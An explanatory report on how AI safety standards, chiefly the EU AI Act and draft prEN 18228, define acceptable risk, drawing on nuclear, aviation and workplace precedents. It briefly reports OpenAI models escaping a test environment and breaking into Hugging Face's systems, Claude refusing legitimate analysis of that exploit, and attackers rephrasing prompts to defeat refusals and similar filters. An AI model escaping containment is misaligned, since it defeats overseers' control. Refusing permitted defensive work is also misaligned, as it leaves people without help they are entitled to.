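# What counts as "safe enough" in AI standards, and how open and closed developers differ

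## What does an AI safety standard decide, and what separates open from closed models?

An AI safety standard specifies what a developer should do, or what its AI system should achieve, to keep the risk of harm at an acceptable level. Lifts, toys and medical devices have had safety standards for decades, but AI is only now getting them. Most of the new standards don't define what level of risk is acceptable. The developer has to find, estimate and reduce the risks, and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

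That gap is harder to accept when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without the developer seeing. Developers that publish their weights and those that don't disagree about what a standard should require when weights are public.

### Who writes standards, and how they gain force

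*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Parliament and Council, 2012), which governs standard-setting in the European Union, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use. The recognised international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. The European bodies are CEN, CENELEC for electrotechnical standards, and ETSI for telecommunications. Each country also has a national body, such as DIN in Germany. CEN and CENELEC work through delegates from the national bodies, while ETSI lets companies and other members take part directly. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes national committees that firms, ministries and civil society groups can join, usually for a fee.

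Companies also write specifications together in consortia such as the World Wide Web Consortium. Under EU law, these are not standards because no recognised body has adopted them, but the Commission can approve individual information technology specifications for use in public procurement.

A voluntary standard can still be hard to avoid. A regulator may turn it into a rule. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, points out that agencies in safety sectors adopt ISO standards for regulatory purposes. A public hospital may refuse to buy anything that does not meet the standard. An insurer may charge more or decline cover, and a court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless may ask what the recognised standard in the trade was. None of this makes the standard law, but a small firm that wants to sell to the hospital may have to meet it anyway.

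### The European route, from legal requirement to presumption

The European Union has a set process for linking voluntary standards to binding law. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out what providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of these standards to complete the process.

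CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers in these fields to run a quality management system.

The European Commission requests a standard and sets its content and deadline after consulting the standards organisations and stakeholder groups. The organisations have a month to accept or refuse. For the AI Act, the Commission adopted its request in May 2023, with delivery due in April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management, where the standard is still a draft.

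A technical committee drafts the standard, in this case Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Its experts join through the national bodies, receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC, and may not reveal working drafts. They must reach consensus before a draft can move on. Consumer groups can also take part. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the drafts. The committee normally tries to reuse ISO and IEC texts, but here the Commission judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, were too far from those of the Act, and it asked for a new standard.

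The complete draft then goes to public enquiry, where national bodies collect comments at home and vote on it. CEN's *prEN 18286* went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025. Countries often want opposite changes, so the working group has to find a compromise or reject some of the comments. It can also delete the disputed passage, but Pouget and colleagues note that the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. A number for acceptable risk would be a likely candidate for deletion.

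After the enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote. Only their representatives may adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC allowed a shortcut. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. According to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the approval stage for EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026.

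A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission checks the text against its request and the Act, and then cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists EN 18286 as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force as a harmonised standard, after the citation, from 14 October.

The citation brings a presumption of conformity. Authorities and courts assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A provider may still ignore the standard and argue from the text of the Act that it complies. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, and with it the presumption. Web shops usually sell the published texts, but the EU's Court of Justice held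 on 5 March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the ruling in a decision that October.

The requested standards cover high-risk systems, whereas the argument over published weights is mostly about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those models, but it carries no presumption of conformity. Legislators have also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, partly to allow more time for the standards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains.

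### What "safe" means for a kettle

The basic vocabulary of risk comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A kettle of boiling water is the same hazard in a locked laboratory as on the edge of a family table, but the risk is higher on the table because a toddler can reach it.

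A kettle designer who follows the guide identifies the likely users, including children and frail people, and considers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as overfilling. The designer then reduces the risk in a fixed order. Design changes come first, such as a wide base that is hard to tip over. Protective devices come next, such as a switch that cuts the power when the water boils. Warnings come last, since people may not read them. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, is never zero, because water hot enough to make tea can scald, and somebody will pour it over a hand.

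When a shop sells a kettle as safe, somebody has accepted the risk that remains. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. What counts as tolerable depends on the "current values of society", on what is achievable, and on factors such as cost and fitness for purpose. The tolerable level can change, and the guide calls for reviewing it when a better design becomes affordable. It also advises against using the word "safe" where a plainer one will do, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers tend to take "safe" as a promise of no risk.

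A risk acceptance criterion is the stated rule for judging whether a residual risk is acceptable. For kettles it might be "no more than one serious scald a year for every million in use" (the figure is invented). Guide 51 has no such term. Its nearest equivalent is "risk evaluation", the procedure for determining whether a risk exceeds the tolerable level, which can only be done once someone has set that level.

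A factory cannot test a kettle against a national scald rate, so a standards committee has to turn the criterion into something an engineer can check. A performance standard sets a required result. Guide 51 gives the example of a mobile machine that must stop within a stated distance from 20 km/h; for a kettle, the standard could set a maximum handle temperature. A process standard instead sets required steps, such that the manufacturer must list the hazards, estimate the risks, act on them, keep records and watch for accidents after sale. EN 18286 is a process standard because it covers how a provider organises its work.

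ISO/IEC say the critical issue for anyone drafting a standard is who assesses the risk. The committee can assess the hazards it already knows or leave the assessment to the manufacturer. With a familiar product, the committee can do most of the assessment. Pouget and colleagues give the example of lead in food, where experts can set a limit in parts per million and a laboratory can check a sample against it without having to decide how much lead is too much. They doubt that the experts writing the AI Act's standards can produce similar numerical limits, because the field is too diverse and too young.

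Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give a further reason. AI is usually one component in a larger system, and an error rate that could be acceptable for filtering posts on a website would be intolerable in a tool for medical diagnosis. They would have general standards prescribe the process and the form of the evidence, and leave the thresholds to standards for each sector. This is sensible where the sector is known, but a general-purpose model goes on the market before anyone knows all the sectors it will be used in.

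### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

How much a developer can do about a risk after release depends on what it has released. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary that favours open release, places models on a spectrum of openness.

Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are at one end of the range. Users send queries and receive answers, but the developer keeps the weights, so it can filter requests, suspend an account, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Users depend on the developer's prices and rules, and on its service staying available.

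Users of an open-weight model can download the weights, run them on their own hardware, even offline, train them further and build products on them. The developer can release an improved version but cannot recall copies of the old one. The downloaded model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, though users can try to remove them with further training. The download does not include filters that the developer runs on its own servers.

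An open-source model is released under a free licence with its weights, its code and information about its training data, so outsiders can study how the weights were produced and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. Adding the code and data information makes little difference to the developer's control after release, because releasing the weights already gives up that control, but it makes more difference to what outsiders can check.

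In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to analyse an attack in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into its systems. It first used Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and made progress. Brookings reasonably counts this in favour of open weights, though an attacker who downloaded the same model would presumably have faced as few refusals.

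"Open" also covers organisations with little in common. Some are companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France and Poolside in the United States. Firms of this kind publish weights and earn money from hosting, from adapting models for customers, or from agents that carry out tasks inside a business. They can treat safety paperwork as a business expense, and a certificate that customers trust may bring in sales. A university laboratory, or a collective like EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers, may have no revenue from its model and no compliance staff. A duty to test and document a model for years after release could end its project. Companies are also better placed to influence the rules, because they can send employees to standards committees, where experts by default receive neither pay nor travel costs. A company that speaks for "the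 open community" may be asking for rules that suit its hosting business.

### What people are disagreeing about

People who argue over AI standards tend to conflate three questions: how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and who decides.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgment that no test result can settle. Two people can read the same statistics on kettle scalds and disagree about whether having hot water justifies one injury per million kettles.

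They can also agree on the one-in-a-million figure and still disagree about whether a laboratory test predicts scalds. Measurement is much less reliable for AI than for kitchenware. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that a small change in the test data can greatly reduce its performance. Two independent laboratories may therefore disagree in good faith about whether a model has passed.

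The candidates for deciding what counts as safe enough include the legislature, the standards committee, the regulator and the developer. Who should decide is already in dispute in Europe. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness in the drafting of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A complainant to her office had earlier questioned the Commission about the mix of experts in JTC 21.

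Answering one of these questions can leave the others unresolved. An open-weight developer might object to a test because it requires logs of what users do, which the developer does not have. That objection is about measurement, and a looser risk limit would not address it. A volunteer project with no seat on the committee might accept both the limit and the test but still object to how they were decided.

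## How have other industries decided how much risk is acceptable?

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and factories have four main methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. They can set a numerical limit, like the invented example of one serious scald per million kettles. They can compare a new risk with risks people already live with, or weigh the cost of each safety measure against the harm it prevents. They can also require the operator to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would be unreasonable. Most regulators combine these methods. The choice also determines who funds the safety measures and who bears the remaining risk.

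### Risks that people already accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in *Science* that people's behaviour could show how much risk is acceptable. He reasoned that a society that has had decades to adjust to cars and power stations has settled on an acceptable balance between deaths and benefits. Economists call such evidence revealed preference. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for a range of activities and compared them with the activities' monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

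The weak point is inferring that people accept a risk because they live with it. A miner in a town with one employer has agreed to the mine's death rate only in a limited sense. Another way to find out what people want is to ask them. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a commentary on Starr's results, mentions surveys as one source of evidence on what risks a society will accept.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues ran such a survey in the 1970s. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most current risks were too high, and they saw little systematic relation between an activity's risks and its benefits. Risk rose with benefit only after the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants said they would accept. This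 undercuts Starr's premise that people accept the risks they currently live with. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but when researchers repeated the exercise almost forty years later with a more diverse group, the ranking of perceived risks had barely changed. Surveys also have a flaw, because respondents can say a risk should be lower without having to give up anything to reduce it.

In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that no method for deciding how much risk is acceptable is free of values. People never accept a risk by itself; they choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits. Drawing up those options and deciding which harms count require value judgments. Starr's method favours the status quo, a survey's results depend on whom the researchers ask, and a cost-benefit calculation needs a price for a life. Cole and Withey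 reviewed the same debate in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981) and doubted that analysts could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

Judging new risks against existing ones tends to preserve the existing distribution of harm. If families near a coal plant have breathed its smoke for thirty years, their exposure becomes the benchmark for the next plant, whether or not anyone compensated them.

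### The American nuclear goals

American nuclear regulators eventually set numerical safety goals based on comparison with other risks. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining the term. For the next two decades, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), officials relied on cautious design and containment and did not quantify the risk they were accepting. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two official inquiries told the Commission to state its safety philosophy. The Commission published draft goals in 1982, a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983, and a final policy in 1986.

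The 1986 policy sets two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the plant should not raise the risk of dying of cancer by more than 0.1% of its existing level.

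When the Commission set the goals, roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year. The limit is a thousandth of that, 5 in 10 million, or one death a year for every two million people exposed to that level of risk. Cancer killed roughly 2 in 1,000 each year, so the cancer limit is 2 in a million. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) sets out the full derivation.

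The Commission's choice of a tenth of one percent was a defensible judgment about how much risk a plant's neighbours should have to accept, but it could not have been derived from death statistics or engineering calculations. Many industry commenters had asked for one percent. The Commission chose the lower ratio because, at that level, people living or working near a plant would have no special cause for concern. It added that a plant exceeding the ratio would not necessarily pose a significant risk.

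A plant operator cannot observe a death rate of one in two million, so the regulators also needed limits on events at the plant itself. The 1983 version of the policy set an objective that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The final policy dropped that objective, though the Commission's advisory committee kept recommending it. The final policy also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Limits of this kind depend on the technology. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance describes the existing ones as surrogates for light-water reactors, the common water-cooled type, and discusses a broader measure for new designs.

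Under a fixed limit, the operator pays whatever it costs to comply and usually passes that cost on to its customers. The neighbours bear whatever risk remains below the limit. Starr, by then at the industry's research institute, argued in 1981 that utilities had a strong motive to spend on safety anyway, because an accident would destroy an expensive plant. But he wanted the regulator to set the requirements for systems such as containment buildings, which protect the public more than they protect the utility's investment.

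### Paying for the next reduction

A limit gives an operator that already complies no reason to reduce risk further. Cost-benefit analysis can provide one by showing whether each additional measure would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expresses that price in dollars per person-rem, a unit of total radiation dose. If a thousand people each receive a thousandth of a rem, their total dose is one person-rem. In 1995 the NRC raised the figure from $1,000 to $2,000. It started with a value of a statistical life of $3 million, the amount it would spend on many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. It multiplied this by the estimated chance of harm from one person-rem, 7.3 in 10,000, to get $2,190, and rounded to the nearest thousand. At that rate, a filter that would spare the surrounding population 500 person-rem is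 worth installing if it costs less than $1 million.

Cost-benefit analysis makes the trade-off between cost and safety explicit, and some people dislike it for that reason. The NRC history records that the advisory committee feared in 1986 that cost-benefit figures would become the main factor in safety decisions, and the final policy left out the cost-benefit criterion. *Risk Within Reason*, an essay on how society manages risks to life, warns that people who bear a risk but do not share the cost of reducing it will probably demand extravagant measures. Conversely, a firm that keeps the profit while others bear the risk will tend to spend too little on safety. An analysis that adds up everyone's costs and benefits will not show who ended up worse off.

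British law can require employers to spend more on safety than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify. They must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and since a mining case in 1949 the courts have read this to mean that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a guard rail costs £10,000 and prevents injuries worth £8,000. A cost-benefit test would reject the rail, but British law would require it, because £10,000 is not grossly more than £8,000. Engineers call a risk reduced this far "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance that an employer's ability to afford a measure does not count, so a university laboratory and a multinational would have to meet the same test.

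The HSE combined this duty with numerical limits. It set them out for nuclear power in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limits divide an individual's yearly risk of death into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
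| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the precautions; usually no detailed case for more |

These figures also rest on comparison. Workers in the most dangerous ordinary occupations already faced a risk of about one in 1,000. The HSE treats the boundaries as guidelines, and most of the assessment work concerns risks in the middle band, where the operator has to show which further measures it considered and why it rejected them. American advisers had proposed a similar structure in 1980, with an upper limit that no plant could exceed, a lower goal, and a duty to make risks "as low as reasonably achievable". They suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death.

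### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. A failure condition that would normally destroy an airliner and kill many people on board must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains where the number came from.

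In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems, as opposed to weather or pilots, caused 10 percent of those accidents. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. That limit covered all catastrophic system failures together, and adding them up for every aircraft was laborious. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in a billion flight hours.

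The arithmetic is correct, but the accident rate is only an order of magnitude, the 10 percent is a rough estimate, and the hundred failure conditions are an assumption made to keep the paperwork manageable. An aircraft with three hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk from its systems. The starting point is also a value judgment like Starr's, because it takes the safety record of existing aircraft as the standard for a new one. The FAA states that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them, along with its other guidance, have had an acceptable record in service.

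Less severe failures have looser limits. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people may happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that significantly increases the crew's workload about once in 100,000. For catastrophic failures, the FAA accepts a calculated rate of up to three times the limit as still "on the order of" one in a billion.

A design that meets the number must also satisfy other requirements. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. A low calculated probability also counts for little if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In one of the FAA's worked examples, two failures have a combined probability of exactly one in a billion, but the design still does not comply because one of them can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours. This creates a 4 in 1,000 chance that it is already present when the other occurs,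 and the rule allows only 1 in 1,000.

Despite its billion-hour limit, aviation does not assess every risk numerically. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews or maintenance workers will make mistakes, so specialists review whether a pilot would notice a warning and have time to act on it. In 2006 the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, was concerned that some safety assessments left out failures in the interaction between people and systems, years before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes made the problem widely known. For evacuation equipment, too many circumstances affect the outcome for anyone to calculate a probability, so the regulator requires particular design features or reliability tests. Complex software is often impossible to test exhaustively, so the industry uses process standards for much of its software. Manufacturers may follow a disciplined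 development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would be worse.

### How much testing would prove such a number?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate *p* would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

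(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that fewer than one kettle in a thousand leaks, a laboratory has to test about 3,000 kettles and find no leak. If one leaks, the laboratory has to test more.

For a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion flight hours without that failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

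Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, so a software update that changes how they drive weakens the case for counting the earlier miles.

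Aircraft manufacturers avoid the thousand-year test by testing parts of the system separately. For example, an aircraft might have two control channels, either of which can fly it alone, and each of which fails once in 40,000 flight hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 1.6 billion hours. Testing each channel to the 1-in-40,000 level takes about 120,000 hours, which is feasible. The combined estimate depends on independence, and a fire or a shared design error could disable both channels at once. The FAA therefore calls for separate analyses to look for such common causes.

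### Would a numerical limit work for AI?

Stating the acceptable risk as a number would let people see the value judgment behind it. Parliamentarians who know nothing about machine learning can still argue about whether one death in a million is too many, and a journalist can ask two developers for the same figure. Without a stated limit, the developer still makes the judgment, but nobody else can check it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that capability thresholds, the limits several companies set on a model's dangerous abilities, can contain an unstated tolerance for risk.

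Concorde's regulators could start from a known accident rate, but AI has no such rate for its worst outcomes. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that this kind of failure can happen, but one event does not give a rate, and it is not obvious whether to count failures per query, per task or per model. Raman and colleagues note that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range, where a regulator would want a clear line. If one analyst's estimate is a hundred times another's and the limit falls between them, a regulator cannot tell whether the system meets it.

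Running enough tests is easier for AI than for cars. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one request in a million, a developer needs about three million requests without a failure, which a computer can send. But the 3/*p* rule holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Someone who wants the instructions will rephrase the question until something works and then share the wording with others, so a chatbot that fails once in 10 million random requests may be almost certain to fail for that person.

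Unlike engine failures, attacks on AI systems come from people looking for weaknesses. The Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 policy on nuclear safety goals on the ground that it had no basis for measuring the risk, and much of the argument about AI concerns this kind of deliberate harm. Adding safeguards also helps less than the two-channel calculation would suggest, because a trick that gets past a model's trained refusals may also get past a filter built on a similar model. If it does, multiplying the two failure rates makes the system look far safer than it is.

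Models also change faster than the evidence accumulates. An airliner may fly for decades in much the same form, while AI developers replace or retrain their leading models within a year or so. When an aircraft is modified, the manufacturer assesses what the change affects and keeps the evidence that still applies. This works when engineers can trace the effects of a change, but further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) links the lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace of change, and describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for the most capable models.

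Regulators also have to decide which harms to count. Nuclear and workplace regulators mostly count deaths. Raman and colleagues include damage to human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values among the severe harms that AI might cause, and there is no agreed way to weigh a death against a damaged election. Nuclear regulators faced a smaller version of this problem in 1980, when their advisers discussed the loss of an important aquifer or of rich farmland but proposed no goal for it because they had no sound basis for a limit. A numerical limit on deaths caused by AI would be possible in principle, but it would leave out harms that many people care about.

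These objections are weaker for AI built for a narrow task. A model that steers a warehouse vehicle can have a limit on collisions per thousand hours, because collisions are easy to count and nobody is trying to cause them. A single overall limit would be much harder to defend for the general-purpose models at the centre of the dispute over published weights. The FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment seems a better precedent for those models, because it shows that a regulator can require specific safeguards and test them when nobody can calculate a probability.

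Supporters of numerical limits can reply that nuclear regulators did not wait for good data. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit relating the frequency of accidents to the radioactivity they released, and in 1973 American regulatory staff suggested a ceiling of one serious accident per million reactor-years. The first full method for estimating the risk of a commercial American reactor appeared only in 1975. When the advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, it conceded that the estimates were uncertain and that decisions would often depend on engineering judgment, but it thought a number would give engineers something to judge against. Raman and colleagues argue similarly about AI, calling for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety for what is still unknown.

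The history only partly supports the reply. People proposed numbers before they could measure the risk, but the Commission adopted its goals eleven years after the method for measuring it appeared. During the trial period, the Commission barred the goals from use in licensing and compared them with a few past decisions. Even the final policy was not meant to be the sole basis for licensing a plant. An AI regulator that followed this sequence could publish a provisional limit now and use it to check whether its rules were strict enough. It would have much less reason to reject a particular model because one contested estimate exceeded the limit.

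## What do official AI standards and laws say about acceptable risk?

The EU AI Act, the main international AI standards and the frontier-model laws of California and New York set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Most of them require developers to set their own rules for accepting risk.

For a few practices, EU legislators decided themselves that the risk is unacceptable. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, bans social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. A provider can't sell such a system even if it shows that it has made the risk small. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note on the amended act, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

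### Who judges the risk under Article 9?

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. These measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable".

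Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or what level of risk counts as acceptable. The act makes the provider responsible for complying with Article 9, so the provider makes the first judgment. For hiring tools and most other high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also checks its own conformity, and no outside body has to review the system before sale. After that, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation. Under Article 82, it can also order changes to a system that complies with the act but still presents a risk.

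The provider must define its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing the system against them. A firm that measures its error rate and then picks a limit just above it has broken this rule, though an inspector would need dated records to prove the violation.

### What the draft European standard adds

prEN 18228 is the standard meant to turn Article 9 into practical steps. Its enquiry draft from May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for accepting risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The committee took this wording almost unchanged from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Medical devices also have more specific standards that limit things like electrical leakage and surface temperature, but hiring tools have no comparable limits.

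The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to property or the environment when it can affect these. It does not cover the provider's own risk of lawsuits or lost sales.

The draft makes management responsible for a policy on how the provider sets its criteria for acceptable risk. Under that policy, the provider sets criteria for each residual risk and separate criteria for the overall residual risk, because risks that are each tolerable may be unacceptable together. The provider then analyses the risks, evaluates them against the criteria, carries out tests, adds controls, and evaluates the risk that remains. After sale, it collects information from use and acts on it.

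The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, which a provider can obtain by observation, measurement or testing. Such data can show how often a tool makes a mistake, but not how many mistakes applicants should have to accept, so the "objective" requirement is weaker than it may seem. The draft's annexes on evidence for acceptability criteria and on fundamental rights are guidance rather than requirements.

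The provider must also take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft describes as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research. A limit that is defensible this year may therefore look lax once competitors routinely do better.

### One hiring tool, two limits

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applications and recommends which ones to reject. The firm first describes the software's intended purpose, which is to sort applications for office jobs while a recruiter makes the final decision. It then considers foreseeable misuse, which the draft says can be intentional or unintentional. A busy recruiter might reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications, and an applicant might hide keywords in white text.

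The firm next looks for hazards. One is that the model has learned to prefer careers without gaps. This becomes a hazardous situation when a recruiter relies on the model's ranking of a qualified applicant who is returning from parental leave. The harm is a lost chance at a job and possibly sex discrimination, since more women than men take long parental leave.

To estimate the risk, the firm asks experienced recruiters to pick out 1,000 qualified applicants with a career break and 1,000 without one. The software wrongly rejects 11% of those with a break and 8% of those without, a gap of three percentage points. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the firm's criterion, so two firms with identical software and test results could reach opposite conclusions.

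| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable gap | 2 points | 5 points |
| Evidence behind the limit | The gap among human recruiters at its clients | The range of gaps in published tests of similar tools |
| Measured gap | 3 points | 3 points |
| Result | Reduce the risk and test again | Accept this risk and assess the overall risk |

Firm A might retrain the model without employment dates, then check that the change has not created a new problem. Firm B can then consider this risk alongside others, such as misread foreign diplomas. If each tool handles 20,000 qualified applicants with a career break every year, Firm A's limit allows up to 400 extra wrongful rejections a year and Firm B's allows up to 1,000.

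Each firm chose a measurable criterion before testing and has data to support it. Since the draft sets no level of acceptable risk, both could comply.

A limit also needs a rule for dealing with uncertainty, because two firms with the same limit could otherwise accept different risks. With 1,000 applicants in each group, sampling error means the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. Firm B passes if only the measured gap of three points has to be below its five-point limit, but fails if the whole range does. To pass under the stricter rule, it would need to test about 650 more applicants in each group, assuming the measured gap stayed at three points.

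Firm B does face some outside constraints. If most competitors achieve a one-point gap, Firm B will struggle to present a five-point gap as the state of the art. EU equality law also prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, whatever limit the provider has set. But a court would usually consider this only after a rejected applicant sued, and few applicants know how software ranked them.

### Where the draft stood at the end of 2026

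National bodies were still collecting comments on the draft standard, prEN 18228, in autumn 2026. DIN's catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists Germany's enquiry as running from 11 September to 11 November. The only AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal was the one on quality management, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported as the first. A provider that followed prEN 18228 therefore gained no presumption that it complied with Article 9.

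The draft may also have trouble passing the Commission's review. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the Commission also planned to assess all the requested standards before their enquiries. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that, under its checklist, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the provider's competence or resources. A standard that has clauses on staff competence and lets each provider choose its own limit does not fit this checklist well.

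The committee can answer that Article 9 calls for a process and a judgment, and that experts who set a level of acceptable risk themselves would be adding to the law. The Commission has already accepted a process standard on quality management, though Article 17, which covers that subject, is explicitly about how a provider organises its work. The lack of a set risk level alone probably won't prevent a citation.

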